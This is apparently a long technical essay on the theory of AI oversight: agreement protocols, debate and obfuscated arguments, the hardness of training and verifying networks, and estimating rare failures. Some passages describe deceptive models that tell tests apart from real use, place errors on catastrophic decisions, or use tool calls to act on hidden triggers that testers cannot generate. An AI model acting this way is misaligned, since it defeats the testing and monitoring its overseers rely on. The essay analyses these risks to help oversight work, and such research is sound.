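A million unrelated objectives of this kind would take about 11 million bits. A user supplying half of those bits, at one yes-or-no answer every ten seconds, would need nearly two years without a break. A separate objective for each state of a world described by 100 yes-or-no facts would mean about 10^30 objectives. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, which follows if the number of independent values is this large.

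The factor N² counts pairs of agents and may matter less. If the score in the example averaged many agents' private numbers, one agent could collect them and send back the total, so the number of bits would grow roughly in proportion to N. People also mostly need AI systems to agree with them rather than with one another.

### The size of the task space

The upper bound comes from a two-stage protocol. As long as the agents disagree, every O(N) messages must surprise at least one agent, ruling out a state that agent had thought possible. Each agent can rule out fewer than D states, so after O(N²D) messages per objective the agents' beliefs are compatible with a common prior. They then adopt that prior and continue with Aaronson's method, in which the number of messages does not depend on D.

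For two agents, one objective and ε = δ = 0.1, the first stage contributes 4D to the bound, where D is the number of states, and the second contributes 1.28 million, ignoring constants. The first stage therefore contributes more once there are more than 320,000 states, and 20 yes-or-no facts produce over a million states.

Nayebi also proves a lower bound that grows with D:

$$\Omega\big(MN^2[D\nu+\log(1/\varepsilon)]\big)$$

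Here ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are, and it is zero if they share a prior. This bound covers only protocols that reconcile the priors in a particular way and in which each bit changes the likelihoods by at most a constant factor. Other protocols might do better, so the dependence on D is less firmly established than the dependence on M.

Nayebi analyses a protocol in which agents with limited computing power simulate one another's reasoning by drawing samples. The bound on its running time grows exponentially with D. Even with two agents, one objective, a common prior and tolerances of one half, the bound on the number of calls to the agents' basic operations has about 19 trillion digits. This is an upper limit for one protocol, so it does not imply that agreement must take that long.

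Sampling protocols of this type have a lower bound on the number of samples they need. If two priors differ by only ν, the agents may need about 1/ν samples to notice. When ν = e^(−D), where D is the number of states, even 20 states require about 485 million samples. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which a system exploits gaps between the stated reward and what people want, is inevitable somewhere in a large task space. A gap that appears only in a rare event barely changes an average score, but it could matter a great deal if the event is a catastrophe.

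### Whether alignment needs agreement on everything

In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi proposed avoiding whatever is inefficient even for ideal agents. That means choosing a small set of objectives that people can agree on, and concentrating tests on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous. One candidate is corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi also recommends protocols that exploit the structure of a task.

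Real objectives often have such structure. If a thousand objectives all depend on the same ten facts about a user, agreeing on those ten facts settles all thousand. Much of the information is also already written down, and a language model learns it in pretraining. Those bits still count towards the lower bound, but nobody has to supply them again.

People also don't always need matching estimates. Nayebi notes that the objective can be whether an action is the best one. In the example, suppose the user and the AI system only need to know whether the score is above one half. They can compare x with 1 − y one binary digit at a time and stop at the first difference. This takes four bits on average, however precisely they know their numbers. A guarantee that covers the important decisions can therefore require much less communication than agreement on every estimate, which counts against premise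 5, the claim that no weaker target is good enough.

Agreement also does not guarantee safety, because a person and an AI system meet the target even if they both believe that a dangerous action is safe. The model assumes that agents are honest, so it does not cover a system that announces one estimate and acts on another.

### What a judge can learn from a debate

A claim that a system never misbehaves may have no short proof, but if it is false, an opponent can refute it by naming one input on which the system misbehaves, for the judge to test. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that people could oversee AI systems this way, by having two of them debate.

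Alice and Bob debate the claim that for every a there is a b such that for every c there is a d that makes the four-variable formula from the first section true. Alice defends the claim and chooses b and d, while Bob attacks it and chooses a and c. Alice always wins by making b the opposite of a and d the opposite of c. The judge looks only at the four final values and checks three clauses.

With n variables, the debate can end in any of 2^n assignments, but the judge checks only the one it reaches. Alice has a winning strategy if the claim is true, and Bob has one if it is false. Deciding claims of this form is PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE if both players are perfect, as Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved.

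*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for problems debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the input's length. If a circuit with s gates can compute the answer, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough, or about 33 for a billion gates. In a simple protocol that uses this many bits, Alice writes down the value of every gate, Bob uses log₂ s bits to point to one that is wrong, and the judge reads that gate's two inputs and its output.

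So the hardness argument now applies to the debaters rather than the overseer, who does not have to solve the problem. Alice's rule was easy to find in the example, but finding winning moves is PSPACE-hard in general, and real AI systems cannot do it for every problem.

### Obfuscated arguments

One remedy is to make the debaters write out every step of the argument. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proved in 2024 that an honest debater with limited computing power can then win. But the full argument may be far too long to write. In recursive debate, Alice splits a claim into subclaims, Bob picks one to challenge, and they repeat this until the judge can settle the remaining claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dispute about a large software change, which could narrow to one function, then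 to one library call, and finally to which version of the library is installed.

Beth Barnes described a serious problem with recursive debate in 2020. Suppose x is the product of two secret 300-digit primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. Bob can quickly disprove this with the Miller–Rabin test, which detects composite numbers without finding their factors. But Alice divides the possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor. To challenge the right interval in every round, Bob would have to factor x, which appears infeasible for numbers of this size. Random guessing would succeed about once in 10^300 attempts.

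This is an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know it contains an error, but neither can find it. Alice has turned an easy question into hard ones, so an honest opponent loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments also arose naturally in earlier experiments.

### Estimating where the error might be

Prover-estimator debate, their reply to this problem, lets Bob express uncertainty instead of having to find the error. Bob starts by giving a probability for the main claim. Each round then has four steps:

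1. Alice states whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob gives a joint probability distribution over the answers to the subclaims.
3. Alice gains if these new probabilities imply an error in the direction that Alice named, and loses if they imply the opposite.
4. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round.

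In the final round, the judge's answer takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. The main claim then has probability zero, as it should, and each subclaim has a 10% chance of being false. Alice can do no better than pick a subclaim at random. It will probably be true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error falls to about 0.01, and Alice earns very little.

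A dishonest Bob could use the same answer against a true claim, and an honest Alice would again find only small errors to exploit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. Let z be the correct answers to the subclaims, and let z′ be a randomly altered version. The decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε > 0,

$$\Pr[z'_i\ne z_i]\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every } i\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}]\le\rho\varepsilon$$

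For example, suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that more than half do. Overturning it takes at least 15 reversals. Reversing 15 of the 60 at random always changes the conclusion and changes each of the 60 with probability 1/4, so ρ = 4. If the conclusion instead needs all 90 subclaims to be true, reversing one at random always changes the conclusion and changes each subclaim with probability 1/90, so ρ = 90. Mathematical proofs are usually fragile in this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could settle mathematical subclaims with computer-checked proofs and use debate for the rest.

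An early version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The corrected version of July 2026 uses the definition above and proves two things about a debate with d rounds:

- If Alice can answer every subclaim of a stable argument on nearly all questions, then on nearly all of them an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
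- For every strategy of Alice's, stable or not, there is a Bob who limits Alice's average reward to Pr[Alice's answer is right]/ρ^(d+1) + η. This Bob is a circuit of size O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²) that can consult Alice's own strategy, where n is the length of the question.

Therefore, if Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds well, Alice's best strategy is to answer nearly all questions correctly. An honest Alice with only a fragile argument may lose, so the protocol gives up some true claims for the sake of safety.

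Stability may be hard to achieve outside such examples. AISI expects most real arguments to contain at least one fragile step, such as an initial interpretation of the question that everything else depends on. Many pieces of evidence may also come from one source, in which case 60 studies provide much less support than they seem to.

### Building the estimator

Bob's circuit is polynomial in size if q is constant, but it can still be very large. Suppose each claim rests on a majority of three subclaims, all of them true, which gives ρ = 1.5. For ten rounds and an η small enough to keep ε in the equilibrium theorem at 1%, the stated size is over 10^13 times n, ignoring constants.

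The theorem shows that this circuit exists but doesn't give a feasible way to build it. The proof starts with a Bob who considers all answers equally likely. Each step finds a test, built from Alice's strategy, that can tell Bob's probabilities from the truth on average, then adjusts the probabilities to defeat that test. After about 2^q/δ² adjustments, no such test has an advantage of δ or more. The circuit is small because few adjustments are needed, but each adjustment requires the correct answers, which take exponential time to compute.

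AISI thinks an exponential-time construction is probably necessary and has asked for a proof or a counterexample. It has also asked which natural assumptions would allow a polynomial-time construction. Actual training would adjust Bob in response to rewards from debates instead of following the proof's procedure, and the theorem does not guarantee that such training finds the estimator.

### A debate without an estimator

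*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a protocol that avoids the problem and handles the same class of stable arguments. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob then either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers, in which case Alice loses, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round.

Bob finds the right probabilities by giving each subclaim a weight so that every set of answers that would change the conclusion if reversed has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total weight of all the subclaims is the fractional block sensitivity, which equals the ρ of the stability condition. In the drug example, Bob can give each of the 60 supporting studies a weight of 1/15, for a total of 4. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least 15 of the 60 answers must be false, so Bob has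 at least a 1/4 chance of finding a false one by picking at random.

Bob only needs to know how the answers combine, not which ones are false. Linear programming finds the weights, although the program can have up to 2^q constraints if the rule for combining answers is less regular than a majority vote.

Over d rounds, Bob ends at a false answer with probability at least ρ^(−d). For ρ = 4 and five rounds, that is at least one debate in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates are enough to expose a false claim with probability 99%. With 90 subclaims per claim, the full tree has 5.9 billion endpoints. The guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate guarantees correctness only on average over questions, and Bob's strategy has to be a response to a particular Alice.

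The new protocol also deals with the argument about primes. The claim that none of ten intervals contains a factor has a ρ of 10, so Alice loses if the limit on ρ is below 10. If x is prime, an honest Alice can give a stable argument instead. A prime passes the Miller–Rabin test for every base, while a composite number passes for at most a quarter of bases. Alice can therefore argue that x passes for most bases, a claim with a ρ of about 2.

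AISI's question about the estimator is still open, but debate on this class of problems no longer depends on the answer. The remaining difficulty is that Alice can win with a true claim only if she finds a stable argument and can answer all of its subclaims. A hard problem may have no such argument that an AI system can find.

Li and colleagues also prove that their protocol is close to the best possible if the debaters can learn about human judgement only by asking for individual verdicts. If ρ is at least a given value at every step of an argument, and every endpoint involves a different question, then any protocol needs at least on the order of ρ^d verdicts to check that argument reliably. Faster computers would not change this bound because it is on the number of verdicts.

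The assumption that human verdicts have no usable pattern is similar to premise 4, that side information does not help. In practice, an AI system can predict many human judgements, and Bob might use such predictions to look for errors where they are likely. But a dishonest Alice could also use them to steer towards questions that people tend to get wrong. Both protocols treat the judge's final answers as correct, and AISI regards systematic human error as a major unsolved problem for debate. Li and colleagues cite experiments that provide some evidence that debate helps weaker language models judge stronger ones, but these experiments do not test whether debate stays reliable when one side deliberately exploits a human judge's mistakes.

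## Whether training produces hard instances

Premise 3 of the argument from hardness is that the instances training produces are no easier than the worst case. Training is the strongest precedent against this premise. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network of three neurons can fit a given set of labelled examples, and later proofs show hardness even for a single ReLU neuron. Yet developers fit networks with about a trillion weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error.

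Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) proved in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* that the general training problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals. The problem is to decide, given an architecture, a set of examples and an error limit, whether any choice of weights keeps the total error within the limit. It is this hard because products of weights can encode polynomial equations, and Wurm's problem of uncertain weights is complete for the same theory for a similar reason. The proof relies on a specially chosen architecture, but *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022) extends the result to ordinary two-layer ReLU networks with two inputs and two outputs. The problem might not be decidable for some other activation functions, according to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024).

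### Large networks and low error

One explanation for the success of training is that practical networks are much larger than they need to be. Blum and Rivest's network has only two hidden neurons, which greatly limits the labels it can fit. A wide enough network can fit any labels on 1,000 distinct inputs. If the inputs are projected onto a random line, they will almost certainly land at 1,000 different positions. A function that bends at each position can pass through all the labels, and a hidden layer with about one ReLU neuron per example can compute it. Finding the weights takes little more than sorting the positions.

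Developers also accept a low error instead of searching for the minimum. Abrahamsen and colleagues study the problem of finding the exact minimum with exact arithmetic, and leave open whether it is hard to come within ε of it.

Neither explanation is sufficient. The wide network fits random labels as well as meaningful ones, so its size does not explain why trained networks do well on new inputs. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) argues that any explanation that works for arbitrary targets must be inadequate, because networks can perfectly represent some functions that gradient descent cannot learn in polynomial time. Parity is the standard example. Real targets must have some property that these functions lack.

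### Learning parities

Each input is a list of n bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is the product of k of these bits, and the learner must find which k. With n = 100 and k = 10, there are 1.7 × 10^13 possible sets. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so about 44 examples contain enough information to identify the right one.

Gradient descent makes poor use of that information because each gradient is an average over the data. Different parities are uncorrelated with one another, so for any suitably scaled quantity that a learner averages, the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1. Its squared correlation with a typical one of the 1.7 × 10^13 candidates is at most about 6 × 10^(−14). Detecting a correlation c above the sampling noise takes about 1/c² examples, or 17 trillion here. A network with a million weights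 averages a million quantities at each step, but that reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of a million at most, and the number of possible sets grows much faster as k increases. Michael Kearns proved that no statistical-query algorithm, the type that includes gradient descent on averaged data, can learn parities in polynomial time.

Accepting an imperfect rule does not help either. A rule that predicts the label 60% of the time has a correlation of 0.2 with the true parity, and no rule can correlate that strongly with more than 25 parities. Finding such a rule therefore narrows the hidden set to at most 25 candidates.

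A different algorithm, Gaussian elimination, solves the problem easily. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2, and elimination solves 100 such equations in about a million steps. But elimination fails if a tenth of the labels are wrong, and cryptographers generally assume that no efficient algorithm can solve this noisy version. That assumption is closely related to the learning with errors assumption.

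Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that a variety of networks learned small parities, even without spare capacity. Training took about n^O(k) steps, which is close to the theoretical limit and grows steeply with k. The error stayed near 50% for most of training and then fell suddenly, although the weights had been moving towards the solution throughout.

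Gradient descent can fail on hard targets for reasons other than getting stuck in a bad local minimum, a point that is worse than the best solution but better than everything near it. Furman and colleagues show this with tree tensor networks, in which small units arranged in a tree combine their inputs by multiplication. These networks can represent parity, a hard target. For every target that such a network can represent, any local minimum that uses the smallest possible weights is also a global minimum. From any other point short of the optimum, some path leads to a lower error without ever increasing it.

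For parity, Furman and colleagues point instead to very flat regions. They start from a network that outputs one half for every input, which is no better than guessing. Moving its parameters by a distance of up to r can reduce the error by at most a constant times r^(n/2+1). For 64 bits and r = 0.1, r^(n/2+1) is 10^(−33). A downhill path exists, but its slope is almost too small for gradient descent to follow. They suggest, but have not proved, that similar flat regions explain why other hard targets are difficult. An absence of bad local minima therefore cannot by itself explain why training succeeds on real tasks.

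### Biased, clustered and hierarchical data

Parities are hard to learn partly because the bits are perfectly balanced. Suppose instead that each bit has an average of μ. Bits outside the hidden set remain uncorrelated with the label, but each bit inside it now has a covariance with the label of

$$\mu^{k-1}(1-\mu^2)$$

A learner can then find the hidden bits one at a time. The table shows roughly how many examples it takes to detect the signal when n = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. The biased bits are +1 three quarters of the time, so μ = 0.5.

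| Hidden bits (k) | Balanced bits | Biased bits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 160,000 | 28 |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10^13 | 470,000 |
| 50 | 1.0 × 10^29 | 5.6 × 10^29 |

Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, proved that if the averages of d input bits are shifted at random, gradient descent on a two-layer network learns any function of a few of those bits from about d² examples. They conclude that the hard cases are rare. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) describes the lower bound for learning such functions as "extremely brittle" and extends the positive results to inputs that depend on one another.

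Noise easily removes a barrier to learning, but this is poor evidence that it removes a barrier to inspection, since Soltanalian's theorem shows that verification stays hard after noise is added to the weights. The last row of the table shows that bias also stops helping when the label depends on many bits, and cryptographic functions typically depend on many.

Real inputs have more structure than a slight bias. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, and the expression levels of some genes rise and fall together. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026) models such data with N hidden bits, each with many noisy copies among the d observed features. The label can be any function of the hidden bits, including their parity. If N = 3 and the three clusters of copies are equal in size, about two ninths of all triples of features contain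 one copy of each hidden bit, whereas only one triple is informative in the original problem.

With a strong enough signal, the number of examples needed grows only like the square of log d, so adding features increases it very little. But N has to stay small, because the theorem allows a number of steps proportional to 2^(2N), which is about a million for 10 hidden bits and 10^30 for 50. For comparison, Cornacchia and Massoulié cite estimates that 784-pixel pictures of handwritten digits vary in about 15 independent ways, and small colour photographs in about 50. Independent ways of varying are not the same as hidden bits, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that few hidden factors alone may not explain success on richer data.

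*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) offers an explanation of how networks could learn more complex targets. People label images with simple features, such as curves and dark regions, and with whole objects, such as cars. If each label is a simple function of simpler labels, a residual network trained one layer at a time can learn all of them in polynomial time. For example, a parity of 50 hidden bits becomes easy to learn if the data also include the product of the first two of those bits, the first three, and so on, because each product depends only on the previous one and one new bit.

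Daniely's theorem requires every example to come with all its labels. With 150 labels that each depend on two others, its bound on the number of examples includes a factor of 150^5, or about 76 billion. Daniely says the hypothesis that real data have such a hierarchy still needs testing. The same effect is also useful in training models to reason. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) gives the example of a parity of three bits, which becomes an easier parity of two once the learner sees one of the bits in a worked solution.

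Such hints affect premise 3 in both directions, because they help explain why training succeeds but also widen the range of functions a network can learn in training. Daniely notes that learning a cryptographic function from its inputs and outputs alone is probably intractable, but that gradient descent can learn any polynomial-size circuit given a suitable set of labels. Language models train on source code, textbooks and worked calculations, which contain many intermediate steps. Developers therefore cannot assume that a network lacks a function just because no efficient algorithm could learn it from plain examples.

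### From fitting to inspection

Fitting a network successfully does not show that it is easy to inspect. Gradient descent has to find only one of enormously many good settings of the weights, and developers can confirm that it succeeded by measuring the error, whereas an inspector must establish something about all the inputs of one given network. Adding neurons makes fitting easier because it creates more good settings, but it also gives the inspector more neurons that can switch on and off.

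Practical verifiers usually finish on small networks, which is direct evidence against premise 3. The evidence for large networks is mostly indirect. Networks with random weights are easier to analyse, but the results may not carry over to trained networks, whose weights are not random. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 numbers, each +1 or −1. If their signs are random, the sum is typically about 32 in size. If training has aligned the signs, the sum is 1,000 in size, and an analysis that assumed independence would underestimate it by a factor of about 30.

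AISI notes that training can also produce qualitatively different networks from identical architectures. Some memorise while others generalise, and some have separate internal modules while others are entangled. Premise 3 could therefore be true for some training methods and false for others, in which case developers could choose the methods that produce networks they can inspect.

The barriers to learning give inspectors some protection. If gradient descent cannot find a cryptographic condition from ordinary data, training is unlikely to create one by accident. Kaneko's lemma extends this to attackers who try to install a condition only through labels. The protection is weaker when the data contain hints. Even then, Daniely's theorem does not prove that training produces networks that are hard to verify, because it bounds only the average error. A network trained to evaluate a 3-SAT formula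 that almost no assignment satisfies can achieve a tiny average error by always answering "false", and that network would be easy to verify.

### Recognising a condition and generating an example

Testing is also difficult because an input that meets a condition can be easy to recognise but hard to generate. If a network misbehaved only on inputs that contained the two prime factors of a particular 600-digit number, testers who had all its weights and understood the condition perfectly could still be unable to produce such an input, though they could recognise one immediately if they saw it.

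A milder form of this gap can arise without cryptography. To learn how an AI agent behaves in real use, testers often build an artificial setting with emails, files and records that must be consistent with each other. If the setting has 10,000 details and each independently has a 99.9% chance of looking genuine, the chance that they all do is about one in 22,000. An agent that can spot any single flaw could therefore identify the setting as a test almost every time, although it could not have built a flawless one itself. Testers can reduce this problem by starting from records of real work.

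*Eliciting bad contexts* (Irving, Bloom and Korbak, 2025) considers a language model that behaves well in one context but in some sense "knows" of a related context in which it would behave badly, for example by inserting a flaw into code. The general task is to find a method that produces the harmful context when given the harmless one. Testers can confirm success by running the model and looking at the output. This may make the task easier than getting a model to reveal what it knows, where there may be no way to check the answer.

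Irving and colleagues expect a solution to need access to the model's internals. A method might find an internal pattern of activity that causes the bad behaviour, then search for text that produces this pattern. In January 2025 they reported that no such approach worked yet. The later benchmark *ContextBench* measures how strongly a method of editing text brings out a chosen behaviour or internal feature, and how natural the edited text remains. Leading methods still struggled to do well on both. Unnatural text is a serious limitation because a model may respond to it differently than to the text it would receive in use.

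Most models produce bad outputs if someone optimises the input hard enough, so a useful method also has to define misbehaviour in a way that excludes contexts that merely force a response from an otherwise well-behaved model. One reader of the post by Irving and colleagues doubted that models store a list of situations in which they would misbehave, and expected them to work out what to do in each situation as it arises. If so, there might be no single internal feature to search for.

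Irving and colleagues accept that it could be harder for a model to construct a bad context than to determine that one exists. They think this gap is not most of the problem in practice, and that solving only the cases without it would remove a lot of risk. This judgement concerns premise 3, because it assumes that conditions resembling one-way functions are uncommon in models that nobody has deliberately sabotaged.

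### Small circuits on top of heuristic functions

AISI proposes a model of trained networks that could make this judgement precise. Researchers who study a network's internals may understand its overall logic without understanding every part. AISI therefore suggests treating the network as a small circuit that calls heuristic functions whose inner workings remain unknown. In a deceptive agent, the circuit might combine the outputs of two heuristics, one that estimates whether the agent is in a test and another that estimates whether anyone will check its work.

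The model excludes cryptographic structure from the top circuit if that circuit is small enough. A circuit with s two-input gates can read at most s + 1 bits, so a 30-gate circuit has at most 2^31 possible inputs, or about two billion, and a computer can try them all. Known circuits for the standard hash function SHA-256 have more than 100,000 gates, which is far too many for the top circuit but tiny compared with a trillion-parameter network. "Small enough" therefore has to mean a few dozen gates, not just small relative to the whole network.

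A tester could set the heuristics' answers directly inside the network, without writing an input that produces them, and try every combination to see which ones lead to bad behaviour. But some combinations may never occur on any real input, so this could cause false alarms. To tell whether an alarm is false, the tester would have to find an input that produces the combination or prove that none exists, and would again face the gap between recognising such an input and generating one.

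A heuristic could also contain cryptographic structure, so the model excludes such structure only with a further assumption about the heuristics, for instance that gradient descent could learn each one from ordinary data. The difficulty of learning parities supports this assumption for plain labels, but intermediate labels weaken it. Tools are another gap, because a very small circuit could pass a string to an ordinary program that computes a hash, then act on the result. AISI notes that current systems already call other models and execute code. The system could then respond to a condition that testers cannot generate, even though its weights contain no cryptographic circuit. Monitoring or restricting tool calls could address this, provided the system cannot do the same calculation in its written reasoning.

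It is not yet clear whether large networks fit this model. The model is useful because it turns premise 3 into a question about structure, which researchers can investigate in real networks. AISI asks whether it is possible to elicit bad contexts in some non-trivial version of the model.

### Random and deliberately placed errors

Even if premise 3 is false for typical cases, success on those cases may not be enough for safety. In its 2025 research agenda, UK AISI points out that learning theory usually guarantees a success rate of 1 − ε and treats the remaining failures as randomly distributed. A sufficiently advanced model could control where those failures occur.

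Suppose ε is 10^(−6) and a system makes 10^9 decisions, of which 1,000 could each cause a catastrophe if made wrongly. The guarantee allows 1,000 errors in total. If errors fall at random, the expected number among the dangerous decisions is 0.001, so the chance of any catastrophe is about one in a thousand. If the system chooses where to err, it can fail on all 1,000 dangerous decisions and no others. The overall error rate is the same in both cases, but the expected number of catastrophes is a million times higher in the second.

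A guarantee that ruled out even one deliberate error over this period would need ε below 10^(−9). To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is that low, developers would need about three billion random tests without a failure. Testing dangerous decisions separately would be far more efficient, but the tests would have to be realistic enough that the system behaves as it would in use.

Combining several outputs is much more effective against random errors than against deliberate ones. If five copies of a model err independently with probability 10^(−6), the probability that a majority err together is about 10^(−17), but voting does not help if all five have learned to fail on the same decisions. UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single response determines the result. This protects against rare lapses but not against errors that the outputs share.

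This concern applies even if a model has no hidden goals, because people trying to get past its safeguards also look for inputs on which it fails, which they can then reuse. Correcting a model during use does not remove the problem, because the guarantees for such training also bound only average performance. AISI lists two possible remedies as open questions. Developers might limit what a system can do in the cases where it fails, or apply the correction to proposed actions before the system carries them out.

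### Evidence for and against premise 3

The most direct evidence would come from training networks of increasing size on the same task and measuring how long a complete verifier takes to check each one. If the time grew slowly over several orders of magnitude in network size, that would be strong evidence against premise 3 for that training method. Exponential growth would support the premise, particularly if it persisted after training designed to make networks verifiable. The failure of a single verifier would be weaker evidence for the premise, because a better algorithm might still succeed.

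For hidden conditions, one team could use ordinary training methods to make models misbehave in particular contexts, and another could try to recover those contexts from the weights. If the second team succeeded consistently, even with larger models and more complex conditions, that would count against premise 3. It would also count against it if decisions about when to behave differently passed through a few dozen gates that combine readable heuristics. The tests should include conditions learned with the help of intermediate labels, since those are the most likely to produce structure that is hard to inspect.

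If a network learned a large balanced parity from plain labels, that would undermine the assumption that the barriers to learning keep such structure out of trained networks. Premise 3 would gain stronger support if a model in use misbehaved, without anyone having planted the behaviour, on an input that testers could recognise but could not generate even with full access to the weights. If errors clustered on high-stakes decisions after adjusting for difficulty, that would suggest that average error rates understate the danger, whether or not the network was hard to inspect.

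## Estimating failures from a network's structure

Random testing is a slow way to measure very low error rates. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to calculate these rates from a network's weights, before any failure has appeared. Its goal is an accurate estimate of how often a network fails rather than a proof that it never does.

The new target is still hard in the worst case. Suppose a network fails on exactly the inputs that satisfy a particular 3-SAT formula with n variables. Its failure rate is zero if the formula has no satisfying assignment and at least 2^(−n) if it has one, so an estimator that was always accurate to within a factor of two would solve 3-SAT. ARC therefore asks only that its estimates be good on average over some family of cases, judged against what sampling achieves with the same amount of computation.

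### Three independent conditions

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a plan that starts with a detector, perhaps built from several AI models, that labels each output as catastrophic or not. One process then searches for input distributions on which catastrophes are likely, while another trains the model to make catastrophes rarer. Both need the probability of a catastrophe on a given distribution, and estimating it by sampling is very slow if catastrophes are rare.

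Suppose the detector raises the alarm only if an output meets three conditions, and each condition holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold together with probability 10^(−18). Seeing one alarm would take about 10^18 runs, or 32 years at a billion runs a second. Testing each condition separately would take about three million runs in total to see each one about once. With 300 million runs, the estimate of each condition's probability would typically be within 10% of the truth, and the product of the three within about 17%.

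The saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. Suppose a single cue that appears in one input in a billion makes all three hold. The true probability is then at least 10^(−9), a billion times the estimate, and a few million runs would probably not include the cue. The estimator therefore has to use the network's structure to check whether the conditions have a common cause. ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read a full description of that structure. The description could be as large as the network and written in a formal language for an algorithm to use.

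Such estimates could also help with inputs that testers can recognise but not generate. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers cannot write a convincing newspaper from 2032, but they can randomise the details they don't know, such as the president's name. If three neurons each check one detail and the model misbehaves when all three are active, an estimator might find that combination in the weights even if no sampled newspaper activates all three. Hilton suggests that an estimator might also handle distributions that testers can describe but not sample from, such as all inputs that a hash function maps to a long string of zeros.

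### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator derives its estimate from how the network computes its outputs, without ever assuming that unexamined inputs behave like examined ones. Suppose there is initially reason to expect an average output of 0, but an estimator then checks 100 of the 2^n possible inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic estimator would estimate it as 100/2^n because it has found no explanation for those outputs that applies to other inputs. If the network does output 1 on every input, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, and a mechanistic estimator given that explanation would revise its estimate.

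The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by Mike Winer, states the average-case form of the matching sampling principle. According to this principle, for any architecture and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator at least matches sampling on average over random instances of that architecture.

A stronger form covers all weights, including trained ones, and gives the estimator advice. Let M_θ(c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ, where c is a context, such as a user's request, and x stands for everything else that varies. For every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for all weights θ, there is an advice string π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, for which the following hold at every tolerance ε > 0:

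1. G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), the cost of about 1/ε² ordinary runs.
2. Its squared error is no worse than that of 1/ε² random samples, on average over contexts:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

3. G is mechanistic.

Without the context c, the advice could simply state the answer. With c, there are too many answers to list.

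Ordinary sampling already meets the conditions on time and error, so the only substantive part of the principle is the word "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Matching sampling is also a low standard for rare failures. If failures have a probability of 10^(−9), a million samples give an expected squared error of about 10^(−15). Always guessing zero gives a lower error, 10^(−18), but is useless for safety. ARC hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every network would have to exploit structure, and would then do much better than sampling on highly structured networks, as trained ones presumably are.

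### Wide random networks

The best result so far is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with L hidden layers of n neurons each, random Gaussian weights and random Gaussian inputs. The task is to estimate a given network's average output from its weights.

The method tracks cumulants, which are summary statistics of the neurons' activity. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far the activity differs from a Gaussian.

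For a single neuron the calculation is easy. If it takes two independent standard Gaussian inputs with weights 0.6 and 0.8, the weighted sum is also a standard Gaussian. Its average after ReLU is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling would need about 3,400 runs to get a typical error of 0.01. In later layers, each neuron adds up the outputs of many neurons that share inputs, so the sum is only approximately Gaussian and the higher cumulants start to matter. The algorithm fixes a maximum order K and works through the network:

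1. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs, where every variance is 1 and everything else is zero.
2. At each weight matrix, it calculates the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the previous layer.
3. At each layer of activation functions, it approximates the function by a polynomial and uses this to estimate the new cumulants, leaving out terms that should be small.
4. At the end, it reports the first-order cumulants of the output.

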